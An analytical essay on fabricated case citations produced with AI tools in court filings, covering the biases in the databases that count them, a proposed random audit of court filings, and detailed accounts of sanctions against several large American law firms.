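Charlotin's list includes fabricated citations from dozens of countries, though not from every country. They occur in very different legal systems, including the American federal courts and the courts of Chile and Israel. That makes it hard to blame any one country's court rules or legal education. It is unknown how much more common the problem is in one country than another.

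Diligence is the hardest part of the claim to test, because none of these lists measures it. Courts have described conduct ranging from bad faith in *Mata* to inadvertent error in *Gharavi*. Howe had practised for 40 years without being disciplined and spent six hours on a draft, so he was hardly indifferent to the work, but neither his experience nor his effort shows that he checked the citations.

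## Which fabricated citations get caught and counted

The judges in *Farris* began to doubt Howe's brief because of its file name. If he had renamed the file, they might have missed the three false quotations, and people who count AI errors would not know about them.

A false citation enters a database only if someone uses AI, the model invents a case, a lawyer or litigant files it, somebody notices, a judge writes about it, the court publishes the decision, and a compiler finds and codes the decision. Potential entries drop out at each step, but not at random, so those that remain are not a representative sample. Statisticians call this selection bias. One form of it, detection bias, arises because some errors are easier to notice than others.

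### From the draft to the database

The first two steps exclude lawyers who didn't use AI and those whose chatbot supplied only real cases. Everyone left on a list of AI errors used a model that supplied at least one fake case, which makes the model hypothesis look stronger than it may be.

Counts based on court filings leave out the fabricated citations that careful firms caught and deleted before filing. This favours explanations that blame firms or pressure, because every firm counted failed to check. The counts also leave out work that never reaches a court, such as letters of advice.

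Next, somebody has to notice the fabrication, and often the opponent does. Avianca's lawyers did so in *Mata*, and the OECD's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes for AI-Generated Errors in Court Filing* (2026) credits an opposing firm with finding the large firm's errors. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a 2026 divorce appeal in the Nebraska Supreme Court, the wife's side filed a motion with a chart of false citations 26 days after the husband's brief. The husband's lawyer had done nothing to correct them until then. An opponent without a lawyer would probably not have produced that chart. Liu and colleagues list several courts that consider opponents, clerks and judges badly placed to check citations.

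Subtle errors are the most likely to escape notice. Of the 20 authorities in the Nebraska court's chart of the husband's brief, the court labelled only four as fictitious cases. Most of the rest were real cases, statutes or rules that the brief misquoted, misdescribed or cited to the wrong place. Opponents often notice an invented case and then check everything else in the brief. That would explain why, in the sample of 50 recent matters from Charlotin's list, nearly every filing with a false quotation or misrepresented source also contained an invented case. A brief that contains only a misquotation may never arouse suspicion. Missing such briefs again biases the count in favour of the model hypothesis, since people misquoted cases long before ChatGPT but seldom made up whole decisions.

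Suspicion also depends on who is filing. Lee quotes a warning that authorities cited by a litigant in person, the British term for someone without a lawyer, call for "extreme caution". If judges follow that advice, they will catch a larger share of the false citations that self-represented people file. The high proportion of such people on the lists would then overstate the support for the model hypothesis, because false citations filed without a law firm count as evidence for it.

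A judge who notices a false citation can decide the motion on other grounds without mentioning it, or the parties can settle first. Charlotin leaves out decisions that mention AI only in passing. Lawyers who admit the error early are probably missing from the record more often than lawyers who don't. Vaquill describes a Colorado lawyer who discovered the problem before a hearing, did not alert the court, and then falsely blamed a legal intern. His suspension produced a disciplinary record. If he had told the judge at once, the court might have written only a sentence or two about it. These omissions favour the firm-fault hypothesis, because the dishonest lawyers stay in the record and make the failure look like a matter of character.

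Publication matters most for comparisons between courts. State courts hear the great majority of American cases, yet federal courts account for about two-thirds of Charlotin's American entries. Some of that gap may come from the kind of briefs federal litigants write, but federal decisions are also much easier to find. One of his earliest British entries, from Manchester, is based on a report in the *Law Society Gazette*, and it is unclear whether the court issued a formal decision. Unequal publication makes it easier to blame a particular country or court system, because the places that publish most appear to have the most fabricated citations.

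The compiler then excludes any decision in which a judge cannot find a cited case but does not mention AI. Of all the losses, this one favors the model hypothesis most directly, because the excluded decisions are the most likely to involve human error.

### Equal conduct, unequal records

In a hypothetical example of how much these losses can matter, two groups of firms each file 1,000 flawed briefs, but opponents and judges treat the two groups differently.

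| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed briefs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that someone catches | 30% | 10% |
| Share of those that a judge writes about | 80% | 40% |
| Decisions on record | 240 | 40 |

Group A appears six times as often, although the two groups behaved identically. The threefold difference in catching and the twofold difference in writing multiply, so moderate differences at separate steps can produce a large overall difference.

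Large-firm lawyers appear in Pfefferkorn's sample about a third as often as their numbers predict. This gap could arise even if they behaved no differently from other lawyers. It would do so if people caught large firms' errors 58% as often as everyone else's and judges wrote about the caught errors 58% as often, since 0.58 × 0.58 is about 0.34. Both figures are plausible, because a judge may give a famous firm the benefit of the doubt, and a large firm has the money to settle or to correct a filing quickly.

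The bias could also run the other way. Large firms tend to face other large firms, which have the staff and subscriptions to look up every citation. If large firms' errors are therefore more likely to be caught, the true gap between large and small firms is wider than threefold. Nobody has measured the catch rate for either kind of firm, so the direction of the bias is unknown.

Filters can hide failures but not create them, so the confirmed cases at large firms are still valid evidence. But claims about which group fails more often could be wrong because of the hidden failures.

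### Attribution by inference

Compilers must also decide whether a model produced the false citation. Most American entries involving lawyers list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified", and the evidence for "Implied" can be weak. In *Hill v. Oklahoma*, from July 2025, a federal court wrote that counsel "may have used AI" or had otherwise "produced exceptionally sloppy work". In *Nash*, the Australian appeal of May 2023, the court said that the appellant may have had some help, perhaps from a program such as ChatGPT. Charlotin coded the tool as "Implied" in both cases, although neither court found that anyone had used a model.

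Using the database entries as evidence about cause is circular when a judge suspected AI because the citation was false. The compiler enters the citation as an AI case, and a reader then cites the database to show that false citations come from AI, which the judge had already assumed.

The inference can still be a good guess about a single brief. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that lawyers write 5,000 briefs with AI and 5,000 without. If 2% of the AI briefs and 0.02% of the others contain an invented case, that makes 100 AI briefs and one other, and a judge who blames AI will be right 99% of the time. Now suppose that 10% of the briefs in both groups have a wrong page number. A judge who blames AI for those will be right only half the time. So the inference is strong for whole invented decisions and weak for ordinary slips, but its strength depends on how often people invent cases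 without AI, and that rate can't be calculated from a database limited to AI cases.

In *Prososki*, the Nebraska Supreme Court judged a lawyer's excuse by the kinds of errors in his brief. The husband's lawyer denied using AI. He said that he had copied citations from Westlaw without verifying them, that the court had granted his extension only on the day the brief was due, and that his laptop screen had cracked that same day. The court accepted that careless copying could explain a handful of slightly wrong reporter numbers, but not quotations that appear nowhere in Nebraska case law or cases that seemed to be made up entirely. This reasoning is stronger evidence against the lawyer's excuse than for AI use, but the suspicion of AI use was correct. According to VinciWorks' *When AI lies*, he said no when a justice asked him outright at the February 2026 hearing whether he had used AI, then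 admitted days later that he had.

The court's opinion, issued in March, describes his denials but not the admission. The court wrote that its analysis is "ultimately the same" whether or not he used AI, because the duties of honesty and care apply either way. This is a sensible rule for lawyers, but it gives judges little reason to find out where a false citation came from, which makes the causes harder to study.

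### *State v. Smith*

Nine months later, on December 4, 2026, the same court decided *State v. Smith*, 322 Neb. 892, in which a criminal appeal brief cited two cases that do not exist. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) recounts that the lawyer conceded this, admitted that she had not checked enough, and could not explain how the cases got there. But she told the court that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of the brief. The court struck the citations and the arguments attached to them and referred her to its disciplinary counsel, but it did not determine where the two cases came from.

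Her denial proves little by itself, as *Prososki* had just shown. Even if she is telling the truth, AI may have been involved. The quoted words cover only writing, so an AI research tool could have supplied the cases before she wrote the section herself. She could also have copied them from another person's draft. It is also possible that no model was involved.

Axis Intelligence, which publishes a tracker of AI incidents, listed *Smith* among 48 documented incidents anyway and entered generative AI as the system involved. Its published method excludes judgments that do not establish where a false citation came from. Part of its screening uses a model that must quote the document exactly. The model could have quoted the lawyer's denial, which contains the words "generative artificial intelligence", but Newsroom America could not tell whether the entry came from that check, another software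 rule or an editor.

Compilers can avoid this problem by putting cases of unknown origin in a separate category, as Macintosh Zheng does with 29 of his 111 Canadian decisions. If AI was involved in none of those 29, its share is 74%, and if it was involved in all of them, its share is 100%. The true share could be below 74%, because in some of the other 82 the court only presumed that AI was involved. Still, readers can see how much depends on inference, which they can't do when a compiler attributes every case to AI.

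### The missing denominator

Calculating an error rate requires both the number of flawed filings and the total number of filings. Court databases include only some of the flawed filings and don't give the total. Vaquill calls Charlotin's list "a harvest, not a census" and points out that nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged. Many of those filings were presumably sound.

The share of AI-assisted briefs that contain a false citation is very uncertain. In the example of the two groups, 24% of one group's flawed briefs reached the record and 4% of the other's did. If the true figure for American lawyers lies in that range, their 587 entries represent between about 2,400 and 14,700 flawed briefs. If they have filed between 100,000 and 10 million briefs with help from AI, the share with a false citation is anywhere from one in 4,000 to one in seven.

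Those two rates would suggest different causes. If the rate is one in seven, ordinary practice is failing, and the cause must be something nearly all users have in common. If it is one in 4,000, the usual precautions almost always work, and the question is what was different about the few offices where they failed.

Charlotin told Robert that he considers the cases few. He makes a citation checker, so this view runs against his commercial interest, which is a reason to take it seriously, but he doesn't have the denominator either.

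Macintosh Zheng, by contrast, calls his count "the floor" and says that "the ceiling is unknown". Anyone who searches decisions cannot see a fictitious case that the judge, the opponent and the parties all missed.

The two views are compatible, because Charlotin compares recorded cases with everything lawyers file, while Macintosh Zheng compares them with all filings that contain false citations. The claim that recorded cases are a minimum is the safer of the two, because it requires only that people sometimes miss a fake, which they plainly do. A list of recorded cases is a minimum for false citations of every origin, but it could slightly overcount AI errors in places if some of the cases coded "Implied" were human mistakes.

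Comparing lists would be an easy way to improve the count. Suppose that Charlotin's 1,058 American matters from early June 2026 and the 889 decisions that UNC Law Library found on Lexis had 800 decisions in common. Ecologists estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping by multiplying the two totals and dividing by the overlap, which here would give about 1,180 decisions in all. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a decision more likely to be on the other. Here it probably does, since a famous case reaches every list, so the estimate would be too low. It would also leave out filings that no judge wrote about.

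### A random audit of court filings

Researchers could find those filings by drawing papers at random from court dockets, including ones nobody has complained about, and looking up every source they cite. They should check papers from before ChatGPT's release in the same way, to measure how often people produce false citations without AI. The increase since then would be a rough estimate of AI's contribution that doesn't depend on anyone admitting to using it.

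None of the case lists discussed so far started from a random sample. Liu and colleagues, who merged their own collection with Charlotin's, also had to rely on filings that someone had already identified. But they built a tool that could help with an audit, a model that checks citations step by step using legal databases. It found several errors in state supreme court briefs written before language models. Anyone who audited only recent filings would therefore blame AI for some mistakes of a kind that lawyers were already making.

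The audit is feasible if it starts by checking only whether each case exists. At the 87 citations per brief found in federal appeals, 1,000 briefs contain about 87,000 citations, and software can look up all of them in CourtListener. If a tenth are missing from that collection, as in the older briefs, a person would have to check about 8,700 by hand, which would take about 145 hours at a minute each. Shorter filings from trial courts would take less time.

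A sample of a thousand briefs would give only a rough overall rate. If one brief in 200 contains an invented case, the sample would include about five of them, and the margin of error would run from about 0.2% to 1.2%. Comparing large firms with small ones would require far more briefs. With 10,000 from each group, a true threefold difference would appear as about 50 briefs with invented cases against 17, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The same sample would settle whether Pfefferkorn's gap reflects how large firms work or how seldom anyone catches them. Checking the briefs by hand would take about 2,900 hours, or a year and a half for one person.

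Checking whether real cases say what the briefs claim is much harder to automate. Liu and colleagues tested their checking agent on 1,300 excerpts, many with errors they had planted. With GPT-5, it found 84.4% of the errors, but its overall score implies that only about four in ten of its alarms were correct. It caught barely half of the wrong page numbers. The share of correct alarms would be even smaller in ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer. People would have to read the sources for at least part of the sample, and many of those sources are behind commercial paywalls. Liu and colleagues recommend on Princeton's technology policy blog that courts provide free access to all case reporters, which would make an audit cheaper and help people without lawyers.

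An audit would still not reveal who had used AI. Canada's Federal Court partly solves this by requiring parties to disclose generative AI in their filings, as Macintosh Zheng notes. A researcher there could compare filings that declare AI use with those that don't, and would know the total number in the first group. But some users will not declare it, and they may be the ones who check their citations least. An audit would also miss the invented cases that lawyers delete before filing. Counting those would require firms to keep their drafts and let someone read them.

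## Large law firms that filed fabricated citations

Court decisions rarely explain how a law office failed to catch a false citation, but judges have required several large firms to explain this in detail. In statements, many of them sworn, the lawyers described who used the AI tool, who edited the draft and who signed it. These firms had research subscriptions, experienced staff and, in most cases, written rules about AI, so their failures help show whether those resources are enough to prevent false citations.

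Seven firms with more than 100 lawyers appear in Pfefferkorn's sample: K&L Gates, Morgan & Morgan, Butler Snow, Goldberg Segalla, Morrison Mahoney, Quintairos Prieto Wood & Boyer, and Spencer Fane. Detailed accounts exist for the first three and for a Delaware firm whose case came after her study.

### An in-house tool at Morgan & Morgan

Morgan & Morgan, a plaintiffs' firm, is the 42nd-largest American law firm by number of lawyers, according to ABA Journal's *No. 42 law firm by head count sanctioned over fake case citations*. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, it represented a family suing Walmart and Jetson Electric Bikes over a fire. On January 22, 2025, the family's lawyers filed motions in limine, which ask a judge to keep certain evidence from the jury. Eight of the nine cases cited in the motions did not exist.

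The U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025) reproduces some of the prompts. Rudwin Ayala, the lead lawyer, wrote the motions in limine and uploaded them to MX2.law, apparently the firm's in-house platform. He asked it to add federal case law from Wyoming on the requirements for such motions, then to "add more case law regarding motions in limine", and then asked for more. Schwartz had done much the same in *Mata*, asking ChatGPT for authority until it supplied some. Unlike Schwartz, Ayala seems to have had access to Westlaw, because his other filings in the case cited real decisions by their Westlaw numbers.

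The motions also carried the electronic signatures of Ayala's supervisor, T. Michael Morgan, and of Taly Goody, a lawyer from another firm serving as local counsel. Neither had received a copy before the filing. Judge Kelly Rankin thought a reader could have spotted the fakes without looking them up, because none had a pincite and they gave only a year, while Westlaw and Lexis citations give the full date.

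Morgan stated in *Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause* (2025) that Ayala had 15 years' experience and no record of problems at the firm. The firm had trained its lawyers, including Ayala, when it introduced the tool in November 2024, about two months before the motions. Ayala told Morgan that he had still thought the tool could research and draft a brief on its own.

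The defendants suggested in their January 29 response that AI might have been used. The family's lawyers did not discover the mistake until Rankin ordered them to explain on February 6, and they withdrew the motions the next day. Rankin fined Ayala $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined Morgan and Goody $1,000 each. He took no action against the firm, which had shown that it trained employees not to use the software as Ayala had.

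The defendants had also reported finding some of the invented cases in ChatGPT, which the family's lawyers had not used. Rankin suggested ChatGPT might have been repeating what the defence lawyers had typed into it earlier in the conversation. If so, a chatbot can appear to confirm a fake case even to someone who already suspects it is fake.

### An outline that passed between two firms

K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using any AI tool until they had completed training on it. The two K&L Gates lawyers who worked on a brief in *Lacey v. State Farm* had no access to such tools and did not use any. The AI errors in the brief came from their co-counsel at Ellis George, a firm of at most 100 lawyers.

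The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to handle disputes over evidence. In April 2025 he asked both sides for short briefs on whether he should inspect documents that the insurer wanted to keep confidential. The declarations attached to his order show how the plaintiff's brief came together:

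- On April 9, Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, emailed K&L Gates an outline with case citations. He was preparing for a trial due to start on April 14, and had used CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool and Google's Gemini. He didn't mention any of them.
- By April 11, Keian Vahedy, an associate at K&L Gates, had written a draft. He checked the cases he had found himself on Westlaw, but not those in the outline. He had once worked at Ellis George, and believed that Copeland's citations were "already cite checked".
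- On April 12, Ryan Keech, a K&L Gates partner, commented on the draft without reviewing its citations.
- On April 13, Copeland told K&L Gates that his firm would finalize and file the brief. Keech presumed that this would include a citation check.
- On April 14, Ellis George filed it. Copeland had assumed that the people drafting the brief would check the cases.

About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Wilner found the arguments persuasive enough to look up the decisions, but could not confirm two of them and emailed the lawyers. Later that day they sent a new version that dealt with those two but still contained about six AI errors. Vahedy's email thanked Wilner for catching the mistakes and did not mention AI. The lawyers checked every citation only after Wilner formally ordered them to explain. They then listed ten that needed correcting,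 some only for a page number or misplaced quotation marks.

Wilner called the episode "a collective debacle" and considered the second filing perhaps the worst part. He struck the briefs, denied the plaintiff the evidence she wanted, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, but did not penalize any individual lawyer. Copeland could not tell which of the three tools had produced the errors, or whether he had made some himself when copying out his notes.

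### A supervisor's additions at Butler Snow

In May 2025, Butler Snow filed two routine motions containing five false citations while defending a former head of Alabama's prison system against a lawsuit by a prisoner, Frankie Johnson. One citation was to *Wilson v. Jackson*, which does not exist, and its Westlaw number belongs to a maritime injury case. *When AI Policies Fail*, by a retired judge (Artigliere, 2025), reports that the firm had received more than $40 million from the state since 2020.

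The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025) traces the citations to Matthew Reeves, a partner. A more junior lawyer, William Cranford, drafted both motions and sent them to his supervisors. Reeves asked ChatGPT for cases to show that lawyers may question a witness while other disputes over evidence are pending and that boilerplate objections are ineffective. He added the results to the drafts without looking them up. Cranford checked the additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motions. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, did not review one motion and skimmed the other, concentrating on the facts and headings.

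The firm's policy prohibited this. In June 2023, the month of the *Mata* ruling, the firm emailed all its lawyers a warning that a model's output could look perfectly researched but be wholly inaccurate. Lawyers who wanted to use a model for research needed written permission from the practice group leader and had to check the results by traditional methods. Lunsford had never received a request for permission. Reeves knew of the policy and admitted breaking it.

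Lunsford also explained why he would not have expected Cranford to check a supervisor's citations. When he or Reeves added authorities, they usually took them from earlier briefs, so they knew the cases existed. This made it reasonable for colleagues to trust the additions. When Reeves took some citations from ChatGPT, they looked no different, and his colleagues trusted them as usual.

Johnson's lawyers exposed the false citations within days. Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, but did not sanction the firm. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reports that she cited the firm's repeated internal warnings as a reason to give the three lawyers more than a fine and reprimand.

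Before Manasco ruled, Butler Snow had hired another firm, Morgan Lewis, to look for more fabricated citations. Twenty-eight lawyers checked over 2,400 citations in 330 filings from cases involving the same group and found no others. Because of that result, Manasco decided not to suspend the three lawyers from practice in her district. Two motions with fabricated citations in about 330 filings is a rate of 0.6%. Few other cases allow such a rate to be calculated, but this one counts every filing, most of them presumably written without ChatGPT, and comes from a group that was examined because it had already filed fabricated citations.

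### The chair of an AI subcommittee

In January 2026, Richard Rollo, who chaired the AI subcommittee at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger, filed a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees. As Brinsa recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), Rollo was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use, and he used it to help draft and condense his arguments. He assigned the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and did not personally verify the authorities before filing.

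The firm's July 2025 policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output for accuracy. More than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training.

The opposing lawyers reported invented quotations and legal propositions five days after the filing. Rollo filed a correction the next day. Vice Chancellor Will found in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026) that it removed the quotation marks from the false statements but left the statements in place. The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, a decision about spending company funds for personal benefit, to support the idea that company officers almost always have a personal stake aligned with the company's. Rollo also complained that his opponents should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court.

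He and the firm later apologized and asked not to be sanctioned, as reported in Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*. In November 2026 Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500. She imposed no sanction on the firm because of its safeguards, and she did not order Rollo to take training because he had already taken several courses and led the firm's own courses.

The opposing lawyers had also complained of fictitious citations, but Brinsa describes the cases as real. If they are real, the error was misrepresentation of authority rather than fabrication. In theory, a tool with retrieval would produce this kind of error, as in Howe's brief in *Farris*.

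| | Morgan & Morgan | K&L Gates and Ellis George | Butler Snow | Richards, Layton & Finger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | MX2.law | CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool, Gemini | ChatGPT | Perplexity Enterprise |
| Source of the AI text | Lead lawyer, who drafted the motions | Ellis George partner, in an outline; K&L Gates associate drafted | Supervising partner, editing a colleague's drafts | Partner who chaired the AI subcommittee |
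| Signer | The drafter and two lawyers who had not seen the motions | Ellis George partner | The colleague who wrote the first drafts | The same partner |
| Rule or training | Training two months earlier | K&L Gates blocked AI tools for untrained lawyers | Written permission and full checks | Review by an experienced lawyer |
| Failed check | Nobody opened the cases | Nobody checked the outline's citations | Signer read only for grammar and typing errors | Partner relied on a junior lawyer and a paralegal |
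| Who noticed | Opponent | Special master | Opponent | Opponent |
| Outcome | $5,000 in fines; drafter removed from the case | $31,100; briefs struck | Three lawyers reprimanded, removed from the case and referred to the bar | $2,500 from the partner |

Other large firms have admitted similar errors. Gordon Rees apologized in 2025 for false citations in an Alabama hospital's bankruptcy case and agreed to pay more than $55,000 in other parties' legal fees. Sullivan & Cromwell apologized in 2026 for AI errors that an opposing firm had found.

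### A wrong title on a real article

Latham & Watkins made a different kind of mistake in *Concord v. Anthropic*, a 2025 copyright case in which it represented the company that makes Claude. An Anthropic employee's expert declaration cited an article with a title and authors that matched no real publication, so the opposing side suspected the source was invented. A Latham lawyer had found a real article through a search and given Claude the link, asking only for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors.

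Pfefferkorn left the case out of her sample because she excluded matters involving experts. A better reason to separate it from the others is that the source existed and supported the testimony. The firm did check the citations but still missed the error. A working link to a relevant article may have reassured whoever checked them. Lawyers who consider formatting a safe use of AI because it involves no research would not expect a mistake there.

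### Why nobody opened the cases

In *Lacey*, each lawyer had a reason to think someone else had checked the citations or would check them. Vahedy relied on Copeland's standards, Copeland on the people drafting the brief, and Keech on the firm that would file it. In other cases, Cranford trusted Reeves because Reeves was his supervisor, Lunsford trusted the motion because Reeves had already reviewed it, and Morgan trusted Ayala's experience. Most of these judgments were reasonable on their own. The same thing happened at a much smaller firm in *Mata*, where LoDuca trusted Schwartz.

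A larger team can therefore be worse at catching errors than one person if its members read the brief but leave the citations for each other to check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lawyer working alone checks the citations in 60% of briefs, leaving 40% unchecked. If three lawyers share each brief and each independently checks only 20% of the time, expecting the others to do it, 51% of briefs go unchecked (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If each of the three checked 60% of the time, only 6% would go unchecked.

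The legal points were also routine. Reeves wanted support for things that lawyers in his field say constantly, and Ayala asked for the basic requirements of a common motion. In *Lacey*, Wilner acknowledged that the false citations came close to describing the law correctly. Readers have little reason to suspect a false citation for a familiar rule, because the sentence it supports is true. Schwartz, by contrast, was working on an unfamiliar question and had already failed to find an answer.

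Courts disagree about how much to blame the last person to receive a draft. Rankin fined Goody although she had never seen the motions. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware fined two lawyers over a brief with invented authorities but spared local counsel, who had received it at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. In both cases, the late recipient was the last person who could have caught the error and had little practical opportunity to do so.

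The lawyers' responses to the first warning are stronger evidence against them than the original filings, because once an opponent or a judge had pointed to a false citation, they had no reason to trust the rest. Yet the *Lacey* team fixed only the two authorities that Wilner had named, and Rollo changed the punctuation. Within three hours of Manasco's order, Lunsford asked to be excused from the hearing, and he admitted that he had not yet begun to investigate how far the problem went. A model's fluent text can explain why someone believed a citation at first, but not why they failed to look it up after being told it was false. Courts write more about lawyers who respond badly, so these examples probably make such responses look more common than they are.

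### What the policies did

Ignorance of the risk does not explain most of these four cases. Copeland had read the California bar's guidance on AI and understood that he had to double-check sources. Reeves knew his firm's rule, and Rollo helped run his firm's training. Only Ayala reported misunderstanding what the tool could do. A warning might have stopped Schwartz in 2023, but by 2025 most of the people who brought false citations into large firms had already been warned.

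The rules shared the weakness of depending on the person using AI to follow them or to tell someone else. Morgan swore that he would have required full verification if he had known AI was involved. Cranford, Vahedy and Keech did not know either. Butler Snow's rule required checks of AI output, but Cranford had no way to tell that he was looking at AI output.

K&L Gates's block worked as designed, since none of its lawyers on the brief used AI, but it had no effect on text from another firm. K&L Gates is one of only two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample, and its failure was not checking another firm's AI research, which changes what the case shows about firm size.

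Butler Snow's permission rule is harder to judge. Lunsford received no requests in almost two years, which could mean that the rule discouraged people from using ChatGPT for research or just from asking. Reeves did not ask for permission. Lunsford, Cranford and two other colleagues swore that they had never used a public chatbot to find citations for a court filing. If that is true, the rule may have worked for four of the five lawyers the judge questioned, but they might have avoided ChatGPT anyway.

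The firms responded with different remedies. Morgan & Morgan began requiring users to click a box acknowledging the tool's limits before each session. The box is another warning to the user, and Ayala had already had training. Butler Snow promised that someone would confirm the existence, accuracy and relevance of every authority before any court filing. This would have caught Reeves's citations even though he did not disclose that he had used ChatGPT, because the check applies to the document however it was written.

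A firm can check every filing and still do it badly. Rollo knew that AI had helped with his brief and assigned two people to check it, but the false quotations remained. In his letter, he blamed the paralegal's review. Will wanted to know what instructions the paralegal had received, which tools the checkers had used, and whether their corrections had made it into the final version.

### Whether resources and rules reduce the risk

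These cases are strong evidence that fabricated citations are not confined to poorly equipped or badly run firms. Rankin contrasted Morgan & Morgan's resources with the limited research access of the firm in *Mata*. Butler Snow had a wealthy client, senior supervisors and a rule almost two years old. The failures also involved different fields of law and different tools, from a public chatbot to software made for lawyers. If neglect is the cause, then these firms were neglectful too, and neglect is a habit that much of the profession shares. The pattern fits the model hypothesis or a shared habit of trusting fluent text better than it fits rare faults in individual firms.

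Fabricated citations filed by large law firms are weak evidence that a firm's organization makes no difference. Suppose that without any controls each lawyer has a 0.1% chance per year of filing a fabricated citation. A firm of 1,000 lawyers then has a 63% chance of at least one incident in a year. If training and rules prevent nine out of ten incidents, the firm's chance falls to about 10%. Among 20 such firms, about two would still have an incident each year and have to explain to a judge why their policy had failed. The other 18 would not appear in any court order. A reader of the orders would conclude that policies don't work, although in this example they prevent 90% of the failures.

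Other evidence suggests that how a firm is organized does matter. Lawyers at large firms appear in the court records only about a third as often as their numbers predict, though this could also be because they file less in court or are caught less often. Most lawyers at the four firms have no recorded incident, and Morgan Lewis's review gives some reason to believe that one group at Butler Snow avoided incidents through sound work rather than luck.

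The false citations also tended to get into drafts in unusual ways. Lunsford called it rare for a supervisor to add legal citations to a draft. Ayala said he had never used AI in this way before, Copeland sent rough notes because he was busy with a trial, and Rollo was testing software that his colleagues could not yet use. Lawyers in trouble have a motive to describe a mistake as out of character, and only Butler Snow's account is backed by an outside review. If the accounts are accurate, the firms' usual checks may have been adequate for research done in the usual way, and the models produced invented cases at points where nobody was used to checking.

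## Pressure on lawyers as a rival explanation

Unrelated firms may fail in the same way because lawyers everywhere work under the same pressures. Trent Copeland, the Ellis George partner whose outline put invented cases into the *Lacey* brief, sent that outline five days before a trial was due to start, and most litigators sometimes face similar deadlines. If pressure is the cause, language models are only the latest source of errors in overstretched lawyers' filings.

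### What unrelated firms share besides a tool

Courts set deadlines without knowing what else a lawyer has due that week. If the client pays a flat fee or a contingent fee (a share of what the client wins), nobody pays for an extra hour of checking. Research databases are also expensive. Senior lawyers hand drafting to juniors, paralegals and freelancers, so the person who signs a brief may not have researched it.

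Lawyers also face pressure to adopt AI, much of it from AI vendors. Thomson Reuters' *Lessons learned from infamous ChatGPT lawyers* advertises savings of up to 240 hours a year. A lawyer who filed one federal appeals brief a month and opened every source would spend about 170 hours a year checking them, or most of the advertised saving.

Fees might explain why plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible for most of Pfefferkorn's cases. Plaintiffs' lawyers often work for contingent fees, while defence lawyers more often bill by the hour and can charge for time spent checking citations. But plaintiffs' lawyers also tend to work in smaller firms, so the fee may not be the reason.

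Canada provides a rough test of whether the cost of legal research explains fabricated citations. Liu and colleagues point out that CanLII, a nonprofit database, gives everyone free access to Canadian judgments, with nearly complete coverage since 2001. One Canadian tribunal wrote that confirming a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". If cost were the main problem, Canadian lawyers should almost never file invented cases.

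Of the 111 Canadian decisions that Macintosh Zheng had found by March 2026, 24 did not involve self-represented litigants. That is about 0.6 per million people, compared with about 1.2 per million for American lawyers on Charlotin's list three months later. Free access to case law may help explain the lower Canadian rate, but differences in dates and search methods could account for much of the gap.

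Fees and profit can't explain *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* either. Rudy Renfer, the federal lawyer who filed the brief, earned a government salary and had no unpaid hours to avoid, though he may have had too much work. He still drafted the brief with an AI tool and did not verify its output.

### What lawyers told the courts

In September 2025, the technology news site 404 Media published explanations from 18 lawyers caught using AI. Its reporters started from Charlotin's database, which then held just over 410 cases, and bought the court records in which lawyers had formally explained themselves. They looked for revealing accounts, so the sample is not representative.

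Lawyers mentioned delegation more often than workload. In the first twelve accounts, seven lawyers said that someone else had written the draft or supplied the citations. Only one, from Indiana, mentioned a busy schedule. He had three days to file a brief, asked his paralegal to write it, and did not review it carefully. Lawyers in Michigan were preparing about 1,500 pages of exhibits for a midnight deadline when, they said, their internet connection failed.

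More time would not have helped some of the others. A Louisiana lawyer said she had verified her citations with a Westlaw product that she had not realised used AI. A California lawyer, whom an appeals court fined $10,000, said he did not know that AI often invents legal sources. A lawyer who doesn't know that has little reason to check for invented cases, even with time to spare.

Three federal cases, all of which Liu and colleagues cite as examples of lawyers pleading lack of time, give a closer view.

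Dennis Desmarais had the best claim to pressure as an explanation. According to *Kaur v. Desso* (Nardacci, 2025), he was trying to stop the deportation of a woman whom immigration officers had caught near the Canadian border. Four days before his brief was due, he went to an urgent care clinic with a respiratory infection, and he lost three days of work. He thought about asking for more time but suspected that the judge would disapprove, because his client had requested emergency relief. So he drafted the brief with Claude Sonnet 4 and filed it without checking it. The brief attributed invented quotations to at least four real Supreme Court decisions.

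Desmarais admitted he had known that AI tools invent citations, so with three more days he might well have avoided the errors. But the government's lawyers pointed out false quotations on June 20, 2025, and he had still not corrected them when Judge Anne Nardacci questioned him four days later.

Felipe Millan, another immigration lawyer, told the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico that he "did not have the time to devote to the project", as The Volokh Conspiracy quotes him. He was charging his client a flat $4,000 and paid a freelance lawyer $750 to write the brief. He found the freelancer through Lawclerk, a company that promises to help lawyers "bill more hours, reduce overhead and increase profit". According to the court's decision in *Dehghani v. Castro* (2025), at least six of the cited cases did not exist. Millan conceded that the other thirteen did not contain the quoted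 language or support the points they were cited for.

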